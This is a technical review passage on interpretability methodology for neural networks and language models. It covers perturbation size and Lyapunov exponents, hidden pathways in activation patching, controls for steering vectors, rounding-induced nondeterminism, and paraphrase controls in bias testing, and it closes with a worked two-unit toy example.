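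The difference is consistent but small. With p at 2.42, an equal mixture has to go only about 6% further than a pure direction. The true value of p may be higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

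Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could come from something other than error correction, such as a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface where natural activations lie. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p also found some that did not behave like features. A high p is therefore evidence that the model treats a direction specially, but it doesn't establish that the direction is a feature, let alone one that the model relies on for a given task.

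### Growth in single layers and in the whole stack

Training made layers more sensitive in two small language models, although plateaus might suggest the opposite. Farid computed finite-time exponents at published training checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-160M, which has 12. Each exponent measures how much a layer stretches its most sensitive direction, after subtracting the growth of the residual stream itself. In the 12-layer model, the average exponent rose from 0.59 to 2.17 during training, so a typical layer went from stretching that direction 1.8-fold to almost ninefold.

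The stretching of the whole stack rose much less, with its exponent, averaged over the 12 layers, going from 0.45 to 0.58. The maximum possible stretching is the product of the layers' largest stretches, and the stack reaches it only if each layer's most stretched direction lines up with the next layer's most sensitive one. These directions became less aligned during training. As a share of the maximum, measured on a logarithmic scale, the whole stack's stretching fell from 52% to 22%. In the 6-layer model, this share fell from 67% to 36%.

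At an exponent of 0.58 per layer, 12 layers together stretch the most sensitive direction about a thousandfold, though part of this is growth of the residual stream. This is moderate only compared with the factor of tens of trillions that perfect alignment would give. Such a large stretch is compatible with plateaus because Farid looked for the single most stretched direction among thousands, using infinitesimal changes, whereas the plateau experiments used larger changes in particular directions. The measurements come from only two small models and eight short prompts, so it is uncertain whether larger models behave the same way.

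A researcher who perturbed one layer and measured only that layer's output would see strong amplification that later layers might largely remove. A direction that still has a large effect at the last layer has avoided most of this damping, which many directions don't. A large response there is therefore more informative than it would be in a network that amplifies everything, but it is still only evidence of influence.

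### When a small response hides reliance

Damping undermines the opposite inference, that a model does not rely on something if perturbing it has little effect. Suppose a model's activation lies well inside one stable region when the subject is singular and well inside another when it is plural. A small perturbation along the line between the two regions has almost no effect in either one, even though the choice of a singular or plural verb depends entirely on which region the activation is in. This resembles the earlier example of an input whose values fall in two separate clusters.

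Whether a direction appears to matter can depend heavily on the length of the perturbation. Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of end-to-end autoencoders beyond their original length. The predictions changed little up to about 50 units and rapidly after that, so a researcher who stopped at 40 would have concluded that these directions hardly matter.

Even a full-sized replacement can have little effect if it covers only one layer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) replaced an activation with one that corresponded to a different answer. Replacing it at a single layer had an effect close to zero in both Qwen and Llama, two families of open models. When the replacement continued through all later layers, both models gave the other answer on every prompt. The single-layer replacement may have had little effect because later layers can restore the original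 information from other tokens. Liu and Chen mention a related effect, self-repair, in which later components compensate for a disturbance, much as undisturbed parts of the brain can compensate for a silenced area.

A weak response to a small perturbation is therefore evidence against influence only at that size and location. To test whether the network relies on an activation, a researcher needs to change it enough to reach another value it normally takes, possibly at several layers at once.

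### States the model never reaches

Large replacements create a different problem, because a combination of ordinary values may be unusual. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. If one activation lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), combining the first coordinate of the former with the second coordinate of the latter gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

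Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce such unnatural activations in practice. These include *mean-difference patching*, which adds the average difference between two classes of activations, and sparse autoencoder reconstructions. The researchers also tested *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the part of an activation that has to be swapped to produce an expected answer.

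An unnatural activation can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. But Grant and colleagues call other unnatural activations pernicious because they switch on a *hidden pathway* that is inactive on natural inputs and can change the model's behaviour.

They give an example with activations of four numbers. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network chooses class A if at least one of them is active. One of these units adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs zero for all four natural activations, so it never contributes to the network's decision on them.

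The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network switches from B to A. The only active unit is the one that natural inputs never activate, even though the intervention looks successful. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation back into the range of natural class A activations, the effect disappeared.

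An unnatural activation may also appear harmless in one context and change the model's answer in another. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this made the activations more natural without lowering the success rate. They note that the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but can't rule them out. They also note that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is only that a vector can control the model's behaviour, the effect doesn't have to use the model's normal mechanism.

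### Detecting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions work through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen made this measurable by planting pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction, and b is slightly larger than any value of u · x on the test prompts. The units are therefore silent on all of these prompts but may become active after an intervention. If an intervention produces the expected answer only while the planted units are switched on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

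Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on subject–verb agreement and on the choice between "he" and "she". They then tested how well detectors separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks.

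| Detector | Pathway drives single neurons outside their normal range | Every neuron stays within its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of activations | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Limiting later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also moving later activity towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

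The distance measures often did worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway can amplify a small, ordinary-looking change enough to tip the decision, whereas the natural mechanism often needs a larger change. The misleading interventions would then look more natural than the genuine ones.

The two better detectors, both from Liu and Chen, rerun the model while keeping its later activity close to what occurs in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much support for the answer disappears. Some of their high scores are unsurprising, because if a planted unit is always silent in natural runs, keeping it close to its natural activity amounts to switching it off. Cases where only the combination of neurons is abnormal are a harder test, and no detector was reliable on all of them.

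These results are a problem for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that flags unnatural patches by their Mahalanobis distance. It treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference the patch is meant to explain. But a patch that works through the natural mechanism should also have a large effect, so effect size can't be used to distinguish it from a harmful one.

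Automated searches were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When single neurons left their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mostly on planted units. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in a Qwen model. Penalizing unnatural later activity reduced the share on the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%, but Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on larger models.

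Planted pathways show how patching can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Makelov and colleagues had earlier constructed a case in which patching worked through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice. Liu and Chen's tests on unmodified models mostly support Wu and colleagues. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range.

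When DAS was barred from using both the direction it would normally choose and the main direction in which activations vary, it still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes depended on abnormal neurons. This suggests that the model's genuine signal is spread over several directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 such successes on subject–verb agreement did depend on abnormal neurons, so it would be unwise to treat those 49 as evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

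The low rates rule out only hidden pathways that push neurons outside their normal range. The same check, when applied to the planted pathways, detected between 80% and 94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when neurons left that range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. Researchers still don't know how often unusual combinations of normal values mislead them.

### Controls of equal length and equal disruption

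*Steering* experiments add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a certain way, for example to make it agree with the user more often. Adding a control vector of equal length can show whether any push of that size would have had the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) calculated steering vectors from examples with and without the target behaviour and compared them with three controls: a random vector of equal length, a vector calculated from the same examples with shuffled labels, and a vector that disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The steering vectors shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from all three controls were near zero.

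Matching vectors by how much they disturb the output is the most useful of these controls for a network that amplifies perturbations unevenly. Two vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts, as the GPT-2 dispute showed. If two vectors disturb it equally but only one produces the target behaviour, general sensitivity can't explain the difference.

The choice of control can change the conclusion. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared a steering vector with several others of the same length. In Qwen, the steering vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random vector had an effect of 0.175, which would normally count as a success. But a steering vector for a different task had an effect of 0.665, so the first vector's effect wasn't specific to its intended content. In Llama, none of the comparison vectors had an effect similar to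 the steering vector's.

A perturbation may have a specific effect other than the one the researcher intended. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of equal length on multiple-choice questions. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer format but 0.00 when the answers were reversed. The vectors may have partly encoded which option to choose rather than the behaviour that option described.

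The output measure can mislead too. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the activations of either the early or the late layers a fifth of the way towards their average, and scored the model on predicting the token three places ahead. The early layers seemed to matter more, relative to the late ones, for solutions to maths problems than for encyclopedia articles. This pattern could be mistaken for evidence that early layers specialise in mathematics.

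Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths solutions. Spaces are the correct prediction much more often there than in the articles, so these predictions raised the maths score and made the late layers look less important for maths. When Li and colleagues excluded spaces, the apparent specialisation reversed in all three models they analysed in full.

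## Rounding errors and reworded prompts in language models

Rounding errors slightly perturb a language model's activations every time it runs, and these errors contain no information about the prompt. If rounding errors alone can change the text a model writes, then the fact that editing the prompt changes the text is weak evidence that the model relied on the edited words.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding can change the output of four open language models. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. They kept the prompts and weights fixed and tested 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of prompts processed together).

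On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations. The test has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. But answer lengths varied widely, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per AIME problem, so the longest and shortest of the 12 answers must have differed by at least 17,000 tokens on average.

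### From a rounding error to a different text

Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (BF16), a number format with only two or three significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. GPUs split long sums into pieces in ways that depend on the hardware and the batch size.

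Rounding errors usually don't affect the text, because the most probable token is far more probable than the next one. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead. All its later predictions could then change, because it was continuing a different text.

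Longer answers contain more near-ties. If rounding flipped one token in 2,000, an answer of 100 tokens would come out the same about 95% of the time, but an answer of 10,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. This is probably one reason the reasoning models varied more than the others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't write long chains of reasoning, and the length of its answers on AIME had a standard deviation of only 211 tokens. However, Yuan and colleagues also capped its answers at 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models.

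In BF16, changing the hardware or batch size altered the text the 7B reasoning model wrote for more than 90% of the MATH500 problems. With 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, this happened for only 2.2% of the problems, and accuracy on AIME did not vary. Rounding therefore almost certainly caused the differences. The exact text was far more sensitive to rounding than the MATH500 score, which varied by only about a point, though gains on some problems may have cancelled out losses on others.

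### Three sizes of perturbation

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined how tiny differences start to grow inside a model. They added a small push to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and measured the change in the last hidden state, from which the model computes its token probabilities. Then they divided the response by the size of the push:

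D = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

Here x is the input, v is a direction of length 1 and ε is the length of the push. In exact arithmetic, D would approach the size of the derivative in direction v as ε shrinks. Islam and colleagues found three regimes on a real computer.

Perturbations below a certain threshold leave every bit of the output unchanged. For slightly larger perturbations, rounding errors dominate, D can be very large, and the direction of the perturbation barely matters. For much larger perturbations, such as 0.1, the response follows the derivative again and is stronger in sensitive directions than in insensitive ones. In number formats with fewer digits, these ranges shift towards larger perturbations.

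For one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, with 32-bit numbers, the threshold was around 10⁻¹⁰ in all 4,096 directions tested, but the derivative ranged from practically zero in the least sensitive direction to 615 in the most sensitive. Just above the threshold, the model therefore responds even to pushes that would have almost no effect in exact arithmetic. These responses come from rounding errors, so they can't show what the model learned to use.

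D can also greatly exaggerate how far the output moves. Islam and colleagues shifted the input in tiny steps along a sensitive direction and divided each change in the hidden state by the length of the step. For Llama on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a general knowledge test, the median ratio was 0 because most steps changed nothing, but a few steps caused jumps that raised the mean to 8.84 million.

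Suppose the input changes in 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹³ each, and the hidden state jumps by 0.0001 at one of them. Dividing the jump by the step size gives a billion, so the average over all the steps is a million, even though the state has moved by only 0.0001 in total. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the largest drift was about 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, the top token's lead over the runner-up stayed the same to four decimal places.

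Jumps this small can change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied for the top score. Islam and colleagues constructed an input at which two tokens were almost exactly tied, then varied it by at most 10⁻⁸ in two directions. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, in a speckled pattern with roughly 800 separate regions. They suggest that rounding errors also explain many failures of systems of cooperating AI agents, but they did not test any such system.

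Averaging removes most of the rounding effect. A single estimate of D in the most sensitive direction was above 900, compared with a true derivative of 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 runs with tiny random noise added to the input, the estimate settled at about 600.

### A hidden difference and a sudden split

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed perturbations from the prompt into the generated text. They added random noise to the prompt's embeddings in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model, and generated answers with greedy decoding.

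Within a single pass through the layers, the difference grew quickly at first, levelled off in the middle and shrank towards the end. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the original perturbation's size raised to the power of 0.993, so doubling the perturbation roughly doubled the difference, as the derivative would predict.

In the generated text, by contrast, about 90% of the pairs of runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the gap between their hidden states sometimes narrowed. Then a single token differed and the runs quickly separated. Exponential curves, which would give a Lyapunov exponent, mostly fitted the gap poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also counted how many tokens the runs produced before the first difference.

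Another of their experiments, which restricted the model's attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, helps to explain the delay. With medium-sized windows, the runs never separated, because the perturbed prompt dropped out of the window while both runs were still writing the same tokens. With large windows, the prompt stayed inside the window and the runs eventually separated. Whenever both runs choose the same token, their input to the next step is identical, so they can differ only through what the model still reads from earlier positions.

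The perturbations may have been too small for the number format. Jaca and colleagues used 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.00049 apart between 0.5 and 1. They say a perturbation must exceed this spacing to be distinguishable from rounding, but they list perturbations of 0.00035 and 0.0004. The comparison isn't exact, because 16-bit numbers are closer together near zero, where many embedding values may be. Jaca and colleagues also report that the response was still proportional at these sizes, which suggests that much of the perturbation survived rounding. Still, 0.0004 is the length of the whole perturbation. Even if it affected only one token, it would change each of that token's 1,536 numbers by only about 0.00001. Rounding could easily have altered the perturbation's size and direction, so a comparison with runs that differed only in rounding would have been useful.

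### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Ordinary text generation doesn't fit the definition of chaos well. Texts consist of discrete tokens, so two texts can't start a millionth apart and then separate exponentially. If a model uses greedy decoding and reads only a fixed number of recent tokens, it has finitely many possible states and must eventually repeat itself. A model that reads everything it has written never returns to the same state, but its text ends after a finite number of tokens, so there is no long run to average over. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent. It seems more accurate to say that language models amplify small differences at near-ties between candidate next tokens.

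Exponents make more sense if the model never chooses a token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* studies a loop in which the next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

F(x) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to that token when its input is a fixed prompt followed by x. F(x) then replaces x, and the loop repeats. The states stay bounded because they are averages of embeddings, and F is smooth, so the exponents are well defined. Soft Thinking, a recent reasoning method, feeds back similar averages, but its context grows as it runs.

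The loop can settle into a repeating text or become chaotic, depending on a steering vector and the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the Jacobian of F is

DF = (1/T) · Σ · J

where T is the temperature, J is the Jacobian of the model's final hidden state, and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, Σ is close to zero and small differences tend to shrink. When several tokens compete, Σ is large and differences can grow. Competition between tokens therefore drives amplification here too, but the change is continuous instead of a sudden switch from one token to another.

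The study ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice with 64-bit numbers, changing only which other runs shared the batch. The most probable tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time their Lyapunov exponents predicted. In a control that kept the matrix shapes the same, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit. Lyapunov exponents can therefore predict whether this kind of loop amplifies rounding errors, at least at high precision. In BF16, nearly all the periodic loops also separated within a step or two.

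Rounding can also create a false exponent. If two runs start a distance ε apart and rounding errors have a much larger relative size σ, the measured growth rate per step is about ln(√2 σ/ε), even if the system is stable. With σ at 10⁻⁷ and ε at 10⁻¹⁰, that is about 7.3, which would look like extreme chaos. To detect the error, a researcher can repeat the measurement with a smaller ε, which raises a false exponent but leaves a true one unchanged. This noise floor is independent of the system's own dynamics, unlike that of a chaotic spiking network.

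Even real chaos in the hidden state may not affect the text. In one loop with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.091 per step, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 recorded steps. A tiny perturbation would eventually have changed the hidden state completely, but presumably would not have changed the text.

Final answers can be similarly stable. The study gave school mathematics problems to three reasoning models and again changed only the batch. Between 14.5% and 28.9% of the answers changed with Soft Thinking, and between 10.2% and 21.5% changed with ordinary random sampling. Nearly all the changes occurred on problems where the model reached its limit of 1,536 thinking steps or 256 answer tokens in at least one run. On problems finished in both runs, only 3 of 480 answers changed with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. Those were probably the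 easier problems, so the rate for long, completed reasoning is still unknown.

### Swapping a patient's gender or rewording a sentence

Researchers often test a language model for bias by changing one feature of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and checking whether the answer changes. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues point out that such an edit also changes the wording, which language models respond to as well. So they compare each edit with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes a similar share of the tokens.

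The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, and left out questions where gender matters. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters on 14.9% of the questions. Rewording a randomly chosen sentence changed them on 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Without the rewording control, the smaller model would have looked twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one, but only the larger one showed a detectable effect of gender beyond its general sensitivity to changes in the text.

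Another language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the paraphrases. In the later experiments, it had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens as the edit, to within half a percentage point. This matching matters because paraphrases that change more tokens also change more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked an 8B model whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

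The share of changed answers, or *flip rate*, misses any shift that doesn't cross the line between two answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues therefore also used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after the edit, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It is about 0.02 for the fall from 95% to 85%. In simulations, the JSD and the KL divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate and two measures of agreement between answers mostly missed. Their advantage was greatest when almost every answer was the same, because an edit then rarely flips an answer.

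### Which effects survive the control

Yang and colleagues applied the control to four more datasets.

| Dataset | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb, 100 patient cases | Gender swapped or removed, or language made uncertain or colourful | 5 of 120 tests significant |
| Q-Pain, 50 patient cases | Race and gender | 5 of 28 comparisons significant, 4 of them with a significant paraphrase effect too |
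| DiscrimEval, 70 decisions about people | 14 changes of age, race or gender | None of the 14 significant |
| Bias in Bios, 4,472 biographies | Gender swapped | Significant on every measure |

The original MedPerturb study concluded that gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. All five effects that survived were for colourful language in the 8B model, and none were for gender. These five may be slightly inflated, because the paraphrases often changed fewer tokens than the colourful rewriting did.

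A simpler control is resampling, which means running the unchanged prompt again with random sampling to see how much the answers vary. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers for each version of the MedPerturb prompts. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than resampling did. The edit also had a significant effect compared with the paraphrase in only two of those 14. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of control may not account for the whole gap. But resampling leaves the wording unchanged, so it can't show how much of an edit's effect comes from the wording alone.

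Some perturbations still show a clear effect under the paraphrase control. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answers to that question.

In Bias in Bios, the model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. To find the direction of the effect, Yang and colleagues fitted a regression, coding a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1. A swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which was highly statistically significant. This shift rarely changed the answer because the log-odds varied far more between biographies, with a standard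 deviation of 15 to 20.

### Objections to a paraphrase as the control

The professor and nurse example suggests caution about the null results, because a consistent bias can be smaller than the scatter that paraphrases cause. Suppose an edit always raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1, while a paraphrase moves them by 3, up or down at random. The paraphrase has the larger effect in every scenario, but over 70 scenarios its shifts average roughly zero, while the edit's average stays at 1.

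This could have happened in DiscrimEval. In the 70B model, changing the person in the scenario from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. This change failed tests of whether the edit alters the answers more than a paraphrase does, regardless of direction. Yang and colleagues did not use the regression here because it applies less directly when every profile differs from a single reference. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a consistent difference in how the model treats the two groups.

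A paraphrase can also change the meaning. One of the controls replaced a "somewhat intense" ache with a "fairly intense" one, which a doctor might read as slightly worse. If the model responds to that difference, the control overstates the effect of rewording alone, making the edit's own effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their medical datasets are small, so a null result means only that they could not distinguish the edit from the control.

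Matching prompt edits by the share of tokens they change is also crude, because one word about a symptom may matter more than ten words of small talk. Matching two perturbations of an activation by length has the same problem when the model is far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

An edit can matter to a patient even if a paraphrase would have had as large an effect. If changing "he" to "she" changes the diagnosis in a run that otherwise repeats exactly, the edit caused the change in that case. Comparing the edit with paraphrases tests whether the model is more sensitive to gender than to wording in general, which is closer to what people mean when they say that it relies on gender.

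### One text, the next token or many answers

In BF16, a reasoning model may generate a different text just because the batch size changed. A single pair of texts, generated before and after a prompt edit, is therefore very weak evidence of what the model relies on.

The next-token distribution is more stable because it doesn't switch suddenly when two tokens are nearly tied. In the "know" and "have" example, the probability of "know" fell by only three percentage points, yet the rest of the text could change. One run per prompt is enough to compute the distributions and compare them using the JSD. The next-token distribution is therefore the best choice for questions that the model answers immediately with a word such as "yes" or "no", if the developer gives access to the probabilities.

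The next-token distribution is a poor measure for a model that reasons before answering. Immediately after the prompt, the next token only begins the reasoning. After the reasoning, the distribution shows what the model concludes from that particular reasoning text, which might be different on another run.

For reasoning models, it is better to run the original, edited and paraphrased prompts many times each with random sampling and compare how often each final answer occurs. Random differences between runs then average out, as they do in response ensembles in chaotic networks. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging over 64 sampled runs per AIME problem instead of 16 made BF16 accuracy less dependent on the hardware setup in all four models. In the 7B reasoning model, the standard deviation across setups fell from 1.7 to 0.4 percentage points.

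The main drawback is the number of runs required. If a model gives each of two answers about half the time, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 800 runs of each version of the prompt. Researchers who want to know about a model's general behaviour can spread the runs over many prompts. They should also let the model finish its reasoning, because if a token limit cuts it short, a harmless difference in length can change the answer. If the questions have known answers, the same runs also show whether accuracy changes, which a test of task reliance requires.

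## A test of reliance worked through on a small network

Nobody knows beforehand which words a language model relies on, so we may not notice when a test gives the wrong answer. In a network of two units, we can work out the right answers by hand and check which tests give them.

The first unit holds a running sum, m, which starts at 0. At each of 21 steps it adds an input x, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The second unit holds a number z, which starts at a random value z₀, uniform between 0 and 1. At each step z doubles and drops its whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4:

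m ← m + x
z ← 2z mod 1

Two different readouts turn the final state into a decision:

- Readout A is "positive" if m + 0.01z is above zero, and "negative" otherwise.
- Readout B is "yes" if z is above one half, and "no" otherwise.

A small difference in z doubles at every step, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. The exponent is the same for both readouts because it depends only on how the state changes.

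For A, the derivative of the score m + 0.01z with respect to z₀ is 0.01 × 2²¹, or about 20,972, compared with 1 for each input. Yet no decision can depend on z₀. Because m is a sum of 21 odd numbers, it is odd and its absolute value is at least 1, so 0.01z is too small to change the score's sign.

B depends entirely on z₀. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crosses the point. After 21 steps, the first 21 digits of z₀ are gone and the 22nd determines the answer. As z₀ goes from 0 to 1, B switches between "no" and "yes" about 4.2 million times. Even the range left by knowing z₀ to three decimal places contains about 4,200 alternating stretches of "no" and "yes", so someone with that knowledge can't predict the answer better than chance.

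Suppose each readout performs its task perfectly. A's task is to report whether most inputs were +1, and B's is to report the 22nd binary digit of z₀.

### A control without the content

A researcher suspects that B's answer depends on whether z₀ is large or small. Moving z₀ across 0.5, by a random distance between 0.1 and 0.2, changes half of B's answers. As a control, the researcher moves z₀ by similar distances without crossing 0.5, and this also changes half of them. So crossing 0.5 has no special effect, and the suspicion was wrong. Neither move changes A's decision.

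A control can also confirm a suspected reliance, in this case B's reliance on the 22nd digit. Flipping that digit moves z₀ by only 0.00000024 and changes B's answer every time. Flipping the 21st digit moves z₀ twice as far and flipping the 23rd moves it half as far, but neither ever changes the answer.

The first comparison doesn't show that B ignores z₀, because the control scrambles the 22nd digit as thoroughly as the move being tested does. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning of a prompt has the same flaw.

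The test's result also depends on which output is measured. A nudge of 10⁻⁷ to z₀ changes A's score at least 20,000 times as much as an equal nudge to m. If the test measures the score, z₀ passes a control matched for size by a wide margin, even though it has no effect on any decision.

### Nudges of different sizes

The next test repeats the perturbation at many sizes. Each perturbation in the table is a random number between plus and minus the size shown, and values of z₀ that leave the range from 0 to 1 wrap around.

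| Largest nudge | A's decisions changed by nudging z₀ | A's decisions changed by nudging m | B's answers changed by nudging z₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | Outside the range of z₀ | 19% | Outside the range of z₀ |

B's response levels off once the nudge reaches about a millionth, because the difference in z is then as large as it can get. The column for m shows how the opposite error can arise. A's decision depends entirely on m, but nudging m has no effect until the nudge is nearly 1, so a researcher who stopped at 0.1 would conclude that A ignores both variables.

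Physicists have a version of the Lyapunov exponent for differences that aren't tiny. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, introduced the *finite-size Lyapunov exponent* for turbulence:

λ(δ) = ln r / (average time for a difference to grow from δ to rδ)

For very small δ, λ(δ) equals the ordinary exponent. In A's score, a small difference caused by z₀ doubles at every step, so λ(δ) is ln 2 for small δ. But the difference can never exceed 0.01, and λ(δ) is zero for any larger δ.

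In *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues found similar behavior in a simple model of the atmosphere with 36 slow variables, each coupled to ten smaller and faster ones. Tiny errors grew at a rate of about 9.9. Once the errors were larger than the typical size of the fast variables, about 0.25, the rate fell to about 0.5, because errors in the fast variables had reached their maximum and no longer added to the growth. Judging the model by its largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the growth rate of tiny errors, would badly underestimate how far ahead the slow variables can be forecast.

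### Ordinary replacements and the loss

To test task reliance, the researcher replaces a variable with its value from another run and measures the rise in the error rate. The ratio used in model reliance would be undefined here because both readouts start with no errors.

Replacing z₀ leaves A's error rate at zero and raises B's to 50%. Replacing one input raises A's error rate to 8.8%, because the new input differs from the old one half the time, and the difference matters only if the other 20 inputs add up to zero, which happens 17.6% of the time. Replacing all 21 inputs raises A's error rate to 50%. The test therefore ranks the variables correctly for A's task, whereas the derivative ranked them in the wrong order.

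The replacement has to be a value that occurs in the data. Researchers often set a variable to its average, but the average of m is 0, and m is never 0 after 21 steps. Suppose A's score were m + 0.01(z − ½). Its normal decisions would still not depend on z, but with m set to 0, the sign of the score would depend on z alone. Setting m to 0 would activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that z is a backup for m.

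Checking how unusual the replacement is wouldn't help much, because 0 is only 1 away from ordinary values of m, while a normal swap often moves m by 4 or more. Liu and Chen had a similar problem with a small classifier that had planted pathways. When they set three distance measures to catch 90% of the harmful interventions, the measures also flagged 93% to 100% of a set of harmless ones.

### Two ensembles

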